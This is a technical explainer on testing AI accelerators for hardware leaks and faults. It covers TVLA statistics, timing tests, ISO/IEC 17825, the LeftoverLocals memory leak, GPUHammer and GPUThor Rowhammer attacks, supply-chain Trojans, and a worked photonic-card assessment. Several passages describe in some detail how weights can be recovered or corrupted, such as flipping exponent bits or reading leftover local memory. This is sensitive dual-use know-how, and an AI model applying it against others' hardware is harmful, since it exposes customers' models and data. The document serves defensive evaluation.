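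Google said it was working on the two memory problems, and the consultants understood that a fix for the timing problem was also under development. Google also said it had corrected a tool for checking its software log. The tool could display false information that an attacker had inserted. The public report lists all 11 findings as "Reported", so it doesn't show that anyone outside Google tested the fixes.

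Other reviews have found more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high risk, from a 12-week review of a similar service for WhatsApp. One issue was that remote attestation didn't guarantee a report was fresh, which can let an attacker reuse an old one. The higher count doesn't show that WhatsApp's service was less secure than Google's, because the two reviewing firms examined different components and may have rated risks differently.

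The most important omissions from Google's review concern the hardware. The consultants considered the TPU platform in the architecture review but didn't later examine it in detail. The scope also excluded the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD published its notice about TEE.fail, an attack that had extracted keys from SEV-SNP, eleven days before the date on the report's final version. An attacker would need physical access to Google's servers, but readers can't learn from the report how well the service would withstand such an attack.

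The consultants also worked remotely, so they couldn't have physically probed a TPU. They needed Google's help to check some claims. For example, to check that a crashing program wouldn't save users' data, they watched over a shared screen while someone at Google made the programs crash. Overall, they judged that the design protects users well against malicious insiders, but that Google as a whole could still expose users' data if it decided to.

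Google says in its technical description of the service that an outside auditor "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". That fairly describes the review, which concentrated on design, code and settings. The consultants had no opportunity to measure the TPU's power draw or radiation, so the review shouldn't reassure anyone about either. Google has promised further outside audits, and Trail of Bits now lists one of the service's server-side memory.

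## How to test a chip statistically for leakage

The simplest way to look for a leak is to check whether a chip's signal changes when its data changes, without trying to steal anything. The usual method is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which Goodwill, Jun and colleagues at the company Cryptography Research set out in 2011 in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. They designed it to let a laboratory test an encryption chip within hours, without trying every known attack. It also works on AI accelerators, with some changes.

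### Comparing two groups of traces

In the most common version, the tester records one group of traces while the chip processes the same data every time, and another while it processes new random data every time. If the signal doesn't depend on the data, the two groups should differ only by chance. The tester compares them at every moment in the trace using Welch's t:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

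The means are each group's average reading at that moment, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (how much the readings vary within each group), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a chance difference between the means, so a t of 3 means the difference is three times that size.

By convention, testers report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. With many traces and no leak, t follows a bell curve and falls outside these limits by chance about 6.8 times in a million, according to *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026). Goodwill and colleagues describe this as more than 99.999% confidence, for which a threshold of 4.42 would have been enough. The threshold limits false alarms at a single moment and isn't based on how much leakage is dangerous.

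The tester has to mix fixed-data and random-data traces while recording. Suppose they record 100,000 fixed-data traces in the morning and 100,000 random-data traces in the afternoon, with noise of 1 millivolt (mV). If the equipment warms up and shifts the afternoon readings by 0.05 mV, t will be about 11 even though nothing leaked. Choosing the group at random before each trace prevents this.

### Sample size and false alarms

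Suppose the data does change the average reading by 0.02 mV, and the noise is again 1 mV. With n traces per group, the average t is 0.02/√(2/n), which reaches 4.5 at about 101,000 traces per group. Doubling the noise quadruples that number to 405,000.

Even with 101,000 traces per group, the tester has only about a 50% chance of detecting the leak, because t varies from one experiment to the next. The number of traces needed depends on the ratio of the difference to the noise:

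| Difference ÷ noise | Traces per group for t to average 4.5 | Traces per group for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.02 | 101,000 | 189,000 |
| 0.01 | 405,000 | 755,000 |
| 0.001 | 40.5 million | 75.5 million |

Attackers can exploit leaks as small as these. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, attacked three encryption devices and found exploitable differences as small as 0.04 times the noise. They argue that evaluators should also care about differences of 0.001 times the noise, because other researchers have succeeded with attacks that used up to 500 million traces.

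Long traces cause false alarms. Under Goodwill and colleagues' sampling guidelines, a GPU running at 920 MHz needs about 3.7 billion samples per second, so a million samples cover only about a quarter of a millisecond. If those samples were independent, a threshold of 4.5 would give about seven false alarms on a chip with no leak.

Goodwill and colleagues therefore require a second, independent set of traces and fail the chip only if t passes the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction in both sets. With a million moments, the chance of this happening accidentally is about 1 in 43,000.

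Another solution is to raise the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of moments. For a million moments and an overall risk of 5%, the threshold becomes about 5.45. In the example, t would reach this threshold on average at 149,000 traces per group, which is fewer than two sets of 101,000. Whitnall and Oswald recommend a correction of this kind over repeating the test.

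Checking the results during recording also adds false alarms. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, took electromagnetic traces of an encryption program and assigned them to two groups at random, so there was no leak to find. Checking after every 1,000 traces gave a false alarm in 2.7% to 12.9% of trials, depending on the recording, compared with 0% to 4.7% for a single check after 4,096 traces.

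The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of traces in advance, or by using a method that allows repeated checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested one such method, which works like a series of bets on which trace in a pair belongs to which group. If there is no leak, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 times the starting stake is at most 5%. On recordings with added noise, the method needed 1.68 to 2.38 times as many traces as a single check. On the original recordings, where the leak was strong, it typically stopped after a few hundred traces or fewer. All the recordings came from one device, but testers can easily check the false-alarm rate of any test setup by assigning traces to groups at random.

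### Adapting the test to AI chips

An AI chip needs separate leakage tests for its inputs and its weights. To test the inputs, the tester keeps the weights the same and compares a fixed input with random ones. To test the weights, the tester keeps the input the same and compares a fixed weight with random ones. Horvath and colleagues used both tests on tensor cores to find the best places for the probe.

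The tester should vary only the secret data. Saarinen's *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes private keys that contain some public information, so a chip can fail a simple test by leaking the public part. The same could happen with a public language model that a company has adapted with LoRA. If the tester varied all the weights, the results would not separate leakage of the public weights from leakage of the company's own, so the tester should vary only the weights the company added.

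The choice of fixed value also affects whether the test detects a leak. Whitnall and Oswald give the example of 15, which is 00001111 in binary and has four 1-bits, the same as the average for random 8-bit numbers. If the chip leaks the number of 1-bits, the fixed and random groups will have the same mean and the test will miss the leak. With a fixed value of 0 or 255, the means would differ by four bits. Testing several fixed values is safest.

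The traces also have to line up, so that each comparison covers the same operation. Goodwill and colleagues expect the vendor to supply a signal that marks the start of the computation. That signal is not enough to align the traces if a GPU changes its clock speed or runs the same work in a different cycle each time. Misalignment, like shuffling, raises the number of traces needed. If a leak is equally likely to fall in any of five cycles, the tester needs 25 times as many traces, or about five times as many if the tester averages each trace over those cycles and the noise in each is independent.

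Fixing the clock speed makes alignment easier, but it can hide leakage caused by a processor slowing its clock. The tester should therefore repeat the test with the settings that customers will use. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes a TVLA test for this kind of leakage.

The weights in analog in-memory chips and photonic processors can drift with time and temperature, which complicates testing. Mixing the fixed and random groups deals with slow drift when only the input changes. Testing the weights is harder, because the tester has to rewrite memory cells or retune heaters, and the same target value can come out slightly different each time. If the tester sets the fixed weights once but keeps rewriting the random ones, the groups will also differ in how recently the chip was written. Rewriting the weights before every trace in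 both groups removes that difference.

If this takes too long, the tester can record short blocks of traces in random order and let the chip return to the same temperature before each block. All the traces in a block then share one writing error, so ten blocks of 10,000 traces are much weaker evidence than 100,000 traces recorded after separate writes.

Test results apply only to the software the chip was running. A different compiler can change the order of operations, a different number format changes which bits flip, and a larger batch makes more multiplications run at once. Two compilers, three number formats and three batch sizes give 18 combinations, or 36 tests if weights and inputs are tested separately. At 202,000 traces per test, that is 7.3 million traces, which would take about four days to record at the 20 traces per second Goodwill and colleagues achieved on a reprogrammable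 chip.

### What a pass or a fail means

A pass means only that the tester found no leak with the chosen data, number of traces and equipment. *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on removing leaks from encryption software, warns that other fixed inputs or more traces could still reveal a leak.

Researchers sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *POLARIS* (2025) describes an encryption design as protected "with 99.999% confidence" if t stays within the limits. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which proposes a defence for Google's Edge TPU, treats a design that passes as secure against first-order attacks, which use one moment of the trace at a time. But 99.999% is the chance that t stays within the limits at a moment without a leak, not the chance that a chip that passes has no leak. In the 0.02 mV example, a tester who stopped at 10,000 traces per group would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance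 of detecting the leak.

Collecting more traces won't help a t-test find a leak that doesn't change the average reading. Suppose the readings in one group are always 5, while half the readings in the other are 4 and half are 6. The means are equal, so t stays near zero, but an attacker could easily tell the groups apart. Defences such as masking can produce leaks like this.

Mikulec and colleagues therefore tried the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole spread of readings, on a microcontroller that shuffled a neural network's multiplications. In one test with 25,000 traces per group, Welch's t never passed its threshold of 4.5, but the Anderson–Darling statistic passed an equally strict threshold at 3 of 108,300 moments. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce about 0.7 false alarms if the moments were independent. However, the team then attacked a weight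 using two moments chosen with the new test, and correctly identified the weight's exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. The attack did worse with moments chosen by Welch's t.

A chip can also pass because the tester measured in the wrong place. *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing* (Goodwill, 2017) points out that finding the signal takes skill and recommends that vendors supply circuit diagrams, connection points and timing signals.

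A fail shows that the data affects the signal, but not that an attacker can recover the secret. In the long-range experiment on a gaming card, TVLA detected a weight's influence, but the attack that followed identified only one of three weights.

An attack can also need fewer traces than TVLA, as Whitnall and Oswald emphasise, because the attacker looks for something specific. Suppose a weight has two possible values whose average readings are 0.02 mV apart, and an attacker has learned both averages from an identical chip. With noise of 1 mV, the attacker needs about 54,000 traces to choose the right value 99% of the time. TVLA needs about 202,000 traces across both groups just for t to average 4.5. A chip that passes TVLA with a given number of traces is therefore not necessarily safe from an attacker who collects the same number or fewer.

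### Measuring what an attacker could learn

A more direct approach is to carry out an attack, such as correlation power analysis, and see how many traces it needs to succeed. The tester repeats the attack with more and more traces and records the key rank, which is the position of the true weight in the attacker's ordered list of guesses. With 256 candidates, an attack that does no better than chance gives an average rank of about 127, and a successful one reaches 0.

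The result depends partly on luck, so the tester should repeat the attack with different traces. Mikulec and colleagues put the same 50,000 traces in ten random orders and averaged the ranks. This works well for small numbers of traces, but at 50,000 all ten attacks use the same data.

Averaging ranks over different weights can also be misleading. If nine weights reach rank 0 and the tenth stays at rank 200, the average is 20, even though the attacker has found 90% of the weights. The share of weights at rank 0 is more informative. Because an inexact copy of a model can still be useful, the tester should also measure how accurate the stolen copy is.

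These tests are slow and need a specialist, who has to work out how the chip computes and then attack many weights. In BarraCUDA, each weight took five or six minutes. A high rank may also mean only that the tester's attack was poor.

Information-theoretic measures try to avoid this dependence on one attack. The main one is mutual information, the average number of bits that a trace reveals about the secret:

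information = uncertainty before seeing the trace − uncertainty after seeing it

A random 8-bit weight has 8 bits of uncertainty. If a noise-free trace showed how many of its bits were 1s, the attacker would learn about 2.5 bits on average. A count of eight would identify the weight as 255, while a count of four would leave 70 candidates.

Noise greatly reduces how much information a trace reveals about a weight. If two equally likely weights give readings 0.02 mV apart and the noise is 1 mV, each trace reveals about 0.00007 bits. An attack that uses only this reading would therefore need at least about 14,000 traces to tell the weights apart reliably.

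To calculate this, the tester needs to know how the readings vary for each possible value of the secret. Recording 1,000 traces for each of 256 weights takes 256,000 traces, and combining several moments can require many more. With too few traces, random variation can look like leaked information. If the tester's model of the readings is wrong, they may underestimate the leak.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
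|---|---|---|---|
| TVLA | Whether the signal depends on the data | Hours of recording | Doesn't show what an attacker can recover |
| Key rank | How well a particular attack works | Expert work and computing for each weight | A better attack may need fewer traces |
| Mutual information | How much the measured signal reveals | Traces for every possible secret | Depends on an accurate model of the readings |

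### Testing for timing leaks

In a timing test, each run gives a single number, the latency, instead of a long trace. The tester chooses between two kinds of input at random and compares how long the chip takes on each. The tool dudect makes this comparison with Welch's t-test, updating the result as measurements arrive.

Timings often don't follow a bell curve because a few runs take much longer than the rest, for example when the operating system interrupts them. Successive runs can also affect each other. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe several newer tools that address these problems. RTLF sets its thresholds by repeatedly resampling the measurements. SILENT allows for dependence between runs and compares quantiles, such as the median or the time that 99% of runs stay below. If one kind of input causes a long delay in 2% of runs, the medians may be the same even though the 99% quantiles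 differ.

BLAQ (2026) withholds the group labels from the measurement program because they could affect the result. It also estimates how large an undetected difference could be. But it compares only averages of various kinds, including one that discards the most extreme measurements, which could include a rare wake-up delay.

The tester also has to decide what to time. To detect the GATEBLEED leak in Intel's AMX, the tester should run a second program on the same core and time that program's AMX multiplications while the model processes the two kinds of input. Timing a padded model's answers would not have revealed the leak.

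The number of measurements needed depends on the noise, as it does for power traces. The longest AMX delay is about 10 microseconds. If timings on the same machine vary by 10 microseconds, about 40 measurements per group are enough for t to average 4.5. Over a network where timings vary by a millisecond, reaching the same average takes about 405,000 measurements per group.

### The current international standard

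ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules*, is the leakage standard for encryption modules. The current edition, published in 2024, replaced one from 2016.

Whitnall and Oswald criticized the 2016 edition, which they read as accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm at each moment. On that reading, a chip with no leak would be more likely to fail than to pass once its traces had about 600 moments, even with a second set of traces. Saarinen reads the 2016 edition as using the threshold of 4.5, but agrees that it didn't properly account for testing many moments. That edition also required only 10,000 or 100,000 traces, depending on the security level, which is too few to reliably detect the smallest leaks that attackers have exploited.

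Saarinen describes a 2021 draft of the new edition that took a better approach, starting from the size of leak that the test should detect: 0.04 times the noise at security level 3 and 0.01 times at level 4. The laboratory then calculated the threshold and number of traces from the error rates it would accept, with a Bonferroni correction. The published rules may differ from this draft, but Secure-IC, whose co-founder was the revision's lead editor, says that testers can now adjust the false-alarm rate.

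The new edition requires only first-order tests, and ISO/IEC describes the assurance it provides as "low to medium". The tests cover encryption operations but not keys moving through the chip. A test for AI chips with the same gap would miss weights that leak on their way from memory to the matrix unit. An appendix on emerging attacks in the 2023 final draft includes timing changes caused by power consumption, but laboratories don't have to test for any of these attacks.

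Saarinen also points out that a pass or fail under the standard doesn't measure how much effort an attack would take. ISO/IEC recommends different pass criteria for simple devices and devices with complex software, which would include most AI accelerators. But a laboratory that adapted the standard to a model's weights would have to decide for itself how small a leak to look for.

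## What an assessment before deployment would include

No standards body appears to have published a complete procedure for checking what an AI accelerator leaks before people rely on it. Vendors and researchers have published guidance on parts of the job, such as memory faults and statistical tests. A full assessment could combine these parts in five steps:

1. State what needs protecting, from whom and in what setting.
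2. List everything on the chip whose state depends on data.
3. Check the design before manufacture.
4. Test the finished chip.
5. Decide how customers may use it and when to test again.

This order is a proposal, as are the recommendations below that have no named source.

### What to protect, and from whom

According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), hardware engineers already start by listing the assets they need to protect. Designers who leave this until late often have to fix problems after manufacture, when doing so costs far more. An accelerator's assets include the model's weights, architecture, inputs and outputs, which a side channel could reveal. They also include correct results and a working machine, since some attackers want to corrupt or crash a model rather than copy it.

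Lee and colleagues describe three kinds of access an attacker might have. Some attackers can reach only the parts around the chip, such as its memory. Memory chips keep their data for a short time after losing power, so a thief can move one to another machine and read it. Other attackers can measure or disturb the accelerator itself, and a third group can add a Trojan during design or manufacture. Lee and colleagues also note that someone who controls the host processor may be able to read the data before it reaches the accelerator. It makes sense to check the host first, because protecting the accelerator achieves little if an attacker can copy the model from the host.

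The setting determines which tests matter most. A thief can take a street camera home and measure it for weeks, so its assessment should concentrate on attacks through close probes, supply pins and stolen memory chips. If the camera runs only its manufacturer's software, tests for leaks between customers can wait. For a card that many customers share in a guarded hall, tests for those leaks come first and physical tests can wait. But if the hall's operator sells confidential computing, the operator is also a potential attacker, and the physical tests become essential.

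It helps to write the goal as a sentence that a test could prove false, such as "A customer who rents part of this card for a week can learn whether another customer is using it, but nothing about that customer's model or data."

### Listing what depends on data

The second step is an inventory of everything that changes with the data and that someone else might observe:

- Power modes, such as the sleep stages of Intel's AMX.
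- Caches, buffers and registers, including whatever a program leaves in them when it ends.
- Converters between analog and digital signals.
- Schedulers, which decide whose program runs next and for how long.
- Sensors and counters that software can read, such as power meters, thermometers and error counts.
- Settings that hold weights, such as memory cells in an analog array or heaters in a photonic mesh.

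For each entry, the vendor should record what data affects it, who can observe it, how long the effect lasts and what resets it. An entry for AMX would have revealed the risk by showing that every program on the same core can time the wake-up delay, and that nothing resets it when the core switches programs.

An assessment should cover error counters, which are easy to overlook because their purpose is to keep a machine reliable. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary program on an NVIDIA GPU can read how many memory errors the GPU has corrected, which helps an attacker find the bits that are easiest to flip. The assessment should also cover management hardware. When Microsoft and Intel reviewed TDX, Intel's confidential computing system, they considered whether the controller that manages a server could serve as a side channel.

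A buyer can't fully check such a list, but can look for omissions by timing each operation after pauses of different lengths and with different data. Any timing difference the list doesn't explain is a good reason to question the vendor.

### Checking the design before manufacture

Before manufacture, engineers can test a simulated chip and correct mistakes by editing the design files. AI agents can now do some of this work. Hasan and colleagues used them to examine NVDLA, NVIDIA's public accelerator design, and focused on a module called the CSB master. This module receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and passes each one to the right part of the chip. Some of those parts move data to and from memory, so a malicious request could expose or corrupt a model.

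The agents listed the module's assets and compared its design with a catalogue of known weaknesses. They noticed that each 50-bit request contains an operation, an address and data, but nothing to show whether the sender has permission. They then wrote a test plan and simulated 31 requests. The module passed 30 of them to working parts of the chip, and the test flagged all 30 as security violations. The other request used an address not assigned to any part of the chip.

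All 30 violations came from one flaw. The module never checks permission, so every request to a valid address counts as a violation. This may not be a flaw in a finished product, because other circuits could block untrusted requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the module itself. They suggest adding a check in front of it, including the sender's identity in each request, or having the module accept only authorised requests.

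The study shows that agents can take a design and produce a working test and a sensible fix. It doesn't show how many flaws they miss, since the team examined one module and didn't plant known flaws for them to find. The team also tested access control but not power draw or timing. For now, designers should probably use such agents as an inexpensive first check and have engineers confirm any findings.

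Designers can also look for physical leaks by simulating the chip's power draw and running the usual statistical tests on the result. For analog chips, the simulation should include imperfect components. Sapui simulated in-memory arrays in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (2026) and found that noise and differences between cells can produce additional signals that depend on the data. A simulation with identical, noise-free cells would miss those signals.

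### Physical and timing tests on the finished chip

For a physical test, the evaluator first uses test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) to find out whether the measured signal depends on the weights or inputs, and then tries to recover them. The test should run the same software as the finished product, since passing with a GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units is little evidence that its tensor cores would pass.

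The evaluator should also measure a program designed to leak, such as one that alternates between writing all zeros and all ones. If the equipment can't detect that leak, a pass on the real model isn't evidence that the model doesn't leak.

Timing tests for leaks between customers should cover every resource their programs share, including processor cores, caches, time slices, memory and the links between chips.

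Each class of chip also needs tests of its own:

| Chip | Test | Leak or fault to look for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | Hold a probe over the chip and change one weight | Bit flips in the running totals | Measured on tensor cores |
| Matrix unit | Time a multiplication after another program has been busy or idle | Wake-up delays | Measured on Intel AMX |
| In-memory array | Record the supply current while changing the input | Share of 1s in the input | Measured on a fabricated chip |
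| In-memory array | Switch on one row and compare the converters' power for different weights | Individual weights | Simulated, with a Trojan |
| In-memory array with magnetic cells | Disturb the supply voltage during a write, restart and read the weights back | Lasting errors in the weights | Measured on magnetic memory holding encryption keys |
| Spiking chip | Compare total power for inputs that cause few and many spikes | Network activity and type of input | Activity measured on an FPGA, type of input simulated |
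| Spiking chip | Hold a small probe over one neuron | Weights and thresholds | Measured on an FPGA |
| Photonic chip | Change one weight and measure the current to the heaters or drivers | Individual weights | Expected from the design |
| Photonic chip | Change one customer's settings and check a neighbour's results | Heat spreading between customers | Expected from simulations |

An assessment would test magnetic cells with voltage disturbances, as in Sapui's experiments on a real memory chip. Disturbances lasting nanoseconds left permanent errors in a stored encryption key, and fewer than 20 pairs of encrypted messages were then enough to recover the whole key. Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI chip's weights, but an array of similar cells could have the same weakness.

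### Data left in memory

Some leaks require no measurement, because one program can read another program's data directly. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports this problem in GPUs from several companies. Each group of processing units in a GPU has a small, fast memory called local memory. On the affected GPUs, nothing cleared this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there.

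A simple test for leftover data in local memory uses two programs. The first fills the memory with a known value, such as 123, and ends. The second reads the memory without writing to it first and looks for that value. It can be less than ten lines long.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 5.5 MB of leftover data each time the GPU ran a piece of a language model, or about 181 MB for one question to a model with 7 billion weights. The attacker first used leftover weights to work out which public model the victim was running. They then needed only the input to the model's last layer, about 4 KB of numbers, which fitted entirely in local memory. They could multiply those numbers by the public model's weights to reconstruct most of the victim's answer.

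The attack required the victim to be using a model the attacker could download, and the team made the attack easier by replacing the software's matrix-vector multiplication with a version that kept the whole input in local memory. They say their version follows common programming practice, so other software may well do the same. An evaluator shouldn't wait for a complete attack before acting, because finding the test value is enough to show that customers aren't properly separated.

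A clean result on one device doesn't show that the manufacturer's other products are secure. Trail of Bits' original announcement, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), reports tests of 11 devices from seven companies. The tests found the leak in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. They found no leak in the Imagination GPUs tested, but Google confirmed that some other Imagination GPUs were affected.

Repairs took a long time. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security notice first published in January 2024, describes a new operating mode that clears registers between programs and stops programs from running side by side. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024, but its target date for some graphics cards was October 2025. The mode is off by default because it can slow the GPU, so an operator could install the update and remain exposed.

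An assessment should therefore repeat the test with the operator's actual settings. It should cover different users, containers and virtual machines, as well as cases where the first program crashes, since a cleanup step at the end of the program may then never run.

### Faults that a neighbour can cause

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. Rowhammer flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. The attack flipped only eight bits across the four blocks of memory tested, but a single flip was enough to ruin a model.

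The damage depended on which bit flipped. In a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536, which turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. One such flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories. Flips in the less significant bits had almost no effect. A fault test should therefore report which bits flipped as well as how many.

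The attack on another customer works only if both customers' data sits in the same block of memory. That can happen when customers take turns on a GPU, but NVIDIA's MIG partitions and confidential computing prevent it. The team also found that error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, stopped the attack. ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that NVIDIA was urging customers to turn ECC on.

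About a year later, Lin and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, defeated that protection. They used a better pattern of memory accesses to raise the number of bit flips on the A6000 from 2 per block of memory to 14,311. ECC on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two, but it may mistake three wrong bits for a single error and change the data to a new wrong value. With ECC on, the attack caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it.

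The team also used the errors to take full control of the host computer. With ECC enabled, they demonstrated this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider they used for the other three models didn't let them turn it on. The attack worked partly because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error it couldn't repair, which gave the attacker time to use the corrupted data. The researchers found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that had other types of memory, including the stacked memory common in data centres.

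These results suggest three fault tests. The evaluator should first count bit flips with ECC off, because ECC hides single errors. The second test should turn ECC on and look for errors that still get through, and the third should check what the chip does between detecting an error and stopping. The A6000 would have passed a test that only checked whether ECC repaired single errors.

### Trojans in the supply chain

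Ordinary factory tests are poor at finding Trojans because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a carefully designed one rarely activates. If a Trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, an evaluator who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

An evaluator can instead look for the extra circuit by removing a chip's layers one at a time and comparing photographs of them with the design. This destroys the chip and requires the vendor's design files, and other chips in the delivery could still differ. Comparing the power draw of chips from several production batches is cheaper, but normal variation could hide a small Trojan.

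Most buyers will have to rely partly on records of who designed and manufactured a chip to judge whether it contains hardware Trojans. Their report should say so, and shouldn't list the chip as having passed a test for Trojans.

### Worked example: renting out a photonic card

Suppose a cloud provider wants to rent out a photonic card with a 64-by-64 mesh whose heaters hold the weights. The card can serve one customer at a time or two at once. The provider trusts its own staff and keeps the card in a locked hall.

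The first test should be for leftover weights. The evaluator loads random weights as one customer and ends the session. They then return as the next customer and send light into one input at a time before loading any new weights. If the heaters still have their old settings, each pass reveals one column of the matrix, so 64 passes could reveal all 4,096 weights. Only the last piece of a large model would still be in the mesh, but an attacker could come back after many sessions and collect more.

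An analog in-memory card with resistive cells would keep its weights without power, so restarting it wouldn't erase them. The provider would have to overwrite the cells and then check that the new values show no trace of the old ones.

Next, the evaluator looks for leftover data in the card's digital memory, as in LeftoverLocals. They also check whether a customer's program can read the heater currents, thermometers or calibration data, or change the provider's settings. Reading each heater's current would let a customer learn the weights without a probe.

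The third test, for heat, is necessary only if the provider wants to serve two customers at once. One program switches at random between two sets of weights while the other repeats a fixed calculation. If switching weights shifts the second program's results by a tenth of their normal noise, the evaluator needs about 7,550 readings for each set to have a 95% chance of detecting it. At one reading per switch, with ten seconds for the temperature to settle each time, that takes about 42 hours. Averaging 100 quick readings after each switch could reduce this to about 25 minutes if the noise in those readings is independent.

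These tests need only the access that a customer or the provider already has, so a small team could probably finish them within weeks. Measuring the card with probes would take longer and need a second card. For this provider, that work could continue after release. The results would lead to decisions like these:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A customer can read the previous customer's weights or data | Block release |
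| A customer can take control of the host or change the provider's settings | Block release |
| Heat or timing reveals a neighbour's weights, inputs or type of model | One customer at a time |
| A customer can change a neighbour's results | One customer at a time |
| A customer can tell only that the card is busy | Accept and tell customers |
| A probe in the locked hall can recover weights | Accept and tell customers, unless the provider sells confidential computing |

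The first two problems must block release because limiting the card to one customer at a time doesn't solve them. The next customer could still find the leftover weights, and someone who controls the host can attack later customers. If the provider advertised confidential computing, the last result should block that offer as well.

Some results will be uncertain. If the heat test finds nothing but could have detected only a large effect, the cautious choice is to start with one customer at a time, because the provider can relax that rule later but can't undo a leak.

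### Who should test, and what it costs

The vendor should test first, since it has the design files and can still change the chip. An independent team should then repeat the most important tests, because the vendor has an interest in a good result. The cloud provider also needs to test the complete machine, since neither the vendor nor the independent team knows exactly how customers will share it.

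Prices are hard to find, but three reviews of Intel's TDX give an idea of how long such work takes:

| Review | Duration | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Google, TDX 1.0 | Nine months | 10 |
| Microsoft and Intel, TDX 1.5 | Four months | 6 |
| Google, TDX 1.5 | Two quarters of 2025 | 5 |

The first review shows the value of early access. Google Project Zero (2023), a team that searches for security flaws, reviewed the source code with colleagues at Google Cloud, and Intel fixed all ten vulnerabilities before the final products came out. The reviewers considered 81 possible attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. The two companies shared a system for tracking problems and held regular technical meetings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Finds Flaws in Intel TDX After Nine-Month Audit* reports that Google wanted the results to inform its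 decisions about deployment. Other cloud providers could require the same early access before buying a new accelerator.

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's researchers built an emulator that ran much of the TDX software without the hardware. The review ended with two intensive weeks on site. Three of the six vulnerabilities broke TDX's central guarantee that customers' virtual machines are protected.

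Even a thorough review can miss vulnerabilities. The Microsoft and Intel team concentrated partly on live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) later covered the same feature for Google and found five more vulnerabilities in TDX. Intel had patched them by the time it published *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. Adding a second team with a different approach may therefore be more useful than giving the first team extra months.

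These reviews mostly examined software and design. Testing a chip for physical leaks would require additional equipment and laboratory time. Evaluators would need a development board, the usual circuit diagrams and timing signals, and permission to load their own weights. They should also have the right to publish their findings.

The report by Hania and colleagues is a good model for publication. It lists what the team examined, what it left out, each vulnerability's severity and the version that fixed it. A leakage report should add the number of traces, the positions of the probes, the chip's settings and the smallest leak the test could have detected. Evaluators can hold back details of an attack until a fix is ready, but they need a deadline. The LeftoverLocals team began contacting vendors in September 2023, and Apple did not reply until three days before the findings became public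 in January 2024.

### When to test again

A new driver or firmware version needs new tests if it changes how the chip allocates memory, schedules programs, saves power or corrects errors. So does a new compiler or number format. A quick check for leftover data would probably be enough after a change to the user interface. Providers should also retest a card before they let customers share it, if they previously rented it to one customer at a time.

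A chip can need new tests even when nothing about it has changed. An assessment of the A6000 in August 2025 could reasonably have accepted the card with ECC on, since that stopped every known attack, but a year later that conclusion was wrong. A notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among researchers, passes on NVIDIA's revised guidance and warns that ECC isn't enough by itself. Operators should combine it with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a card can reach. They should also watch for unusual errors and reconsider which customers share a GPU.

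Neither new precaution is complete. Lin and colleagues could still take over the host with the IOMMU on by using a triple-bit error, although they found only one suitable error of that kind. They also found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator relying on it might miss part of an attack.

Because new attacks will appear after a chip goes on sale, operators need to be able to change some of its settings:

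- Error correction.
- Power-saving stages, such as those in AMX.
- The clearing of memory and registers between programs.
- The number of customers who can share a chip, and how they share it.
- Permission to read sensors and error counters.

The operator should control these settings, not the customers. In 2025, Lin and colleagues noted that Amazon and Google let cloud customers switch off ECC in their virtual machines. Switching it off is reasonable for a customer who has a whole GPU and wants more speed, but on a shared GPU it could expose the other customers.

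Changing settings can't solve every problem. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the GPUThor researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware and advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. Providers can follow that advice with the cards they already own, but they would lose the income from renting one card to several customers at once.
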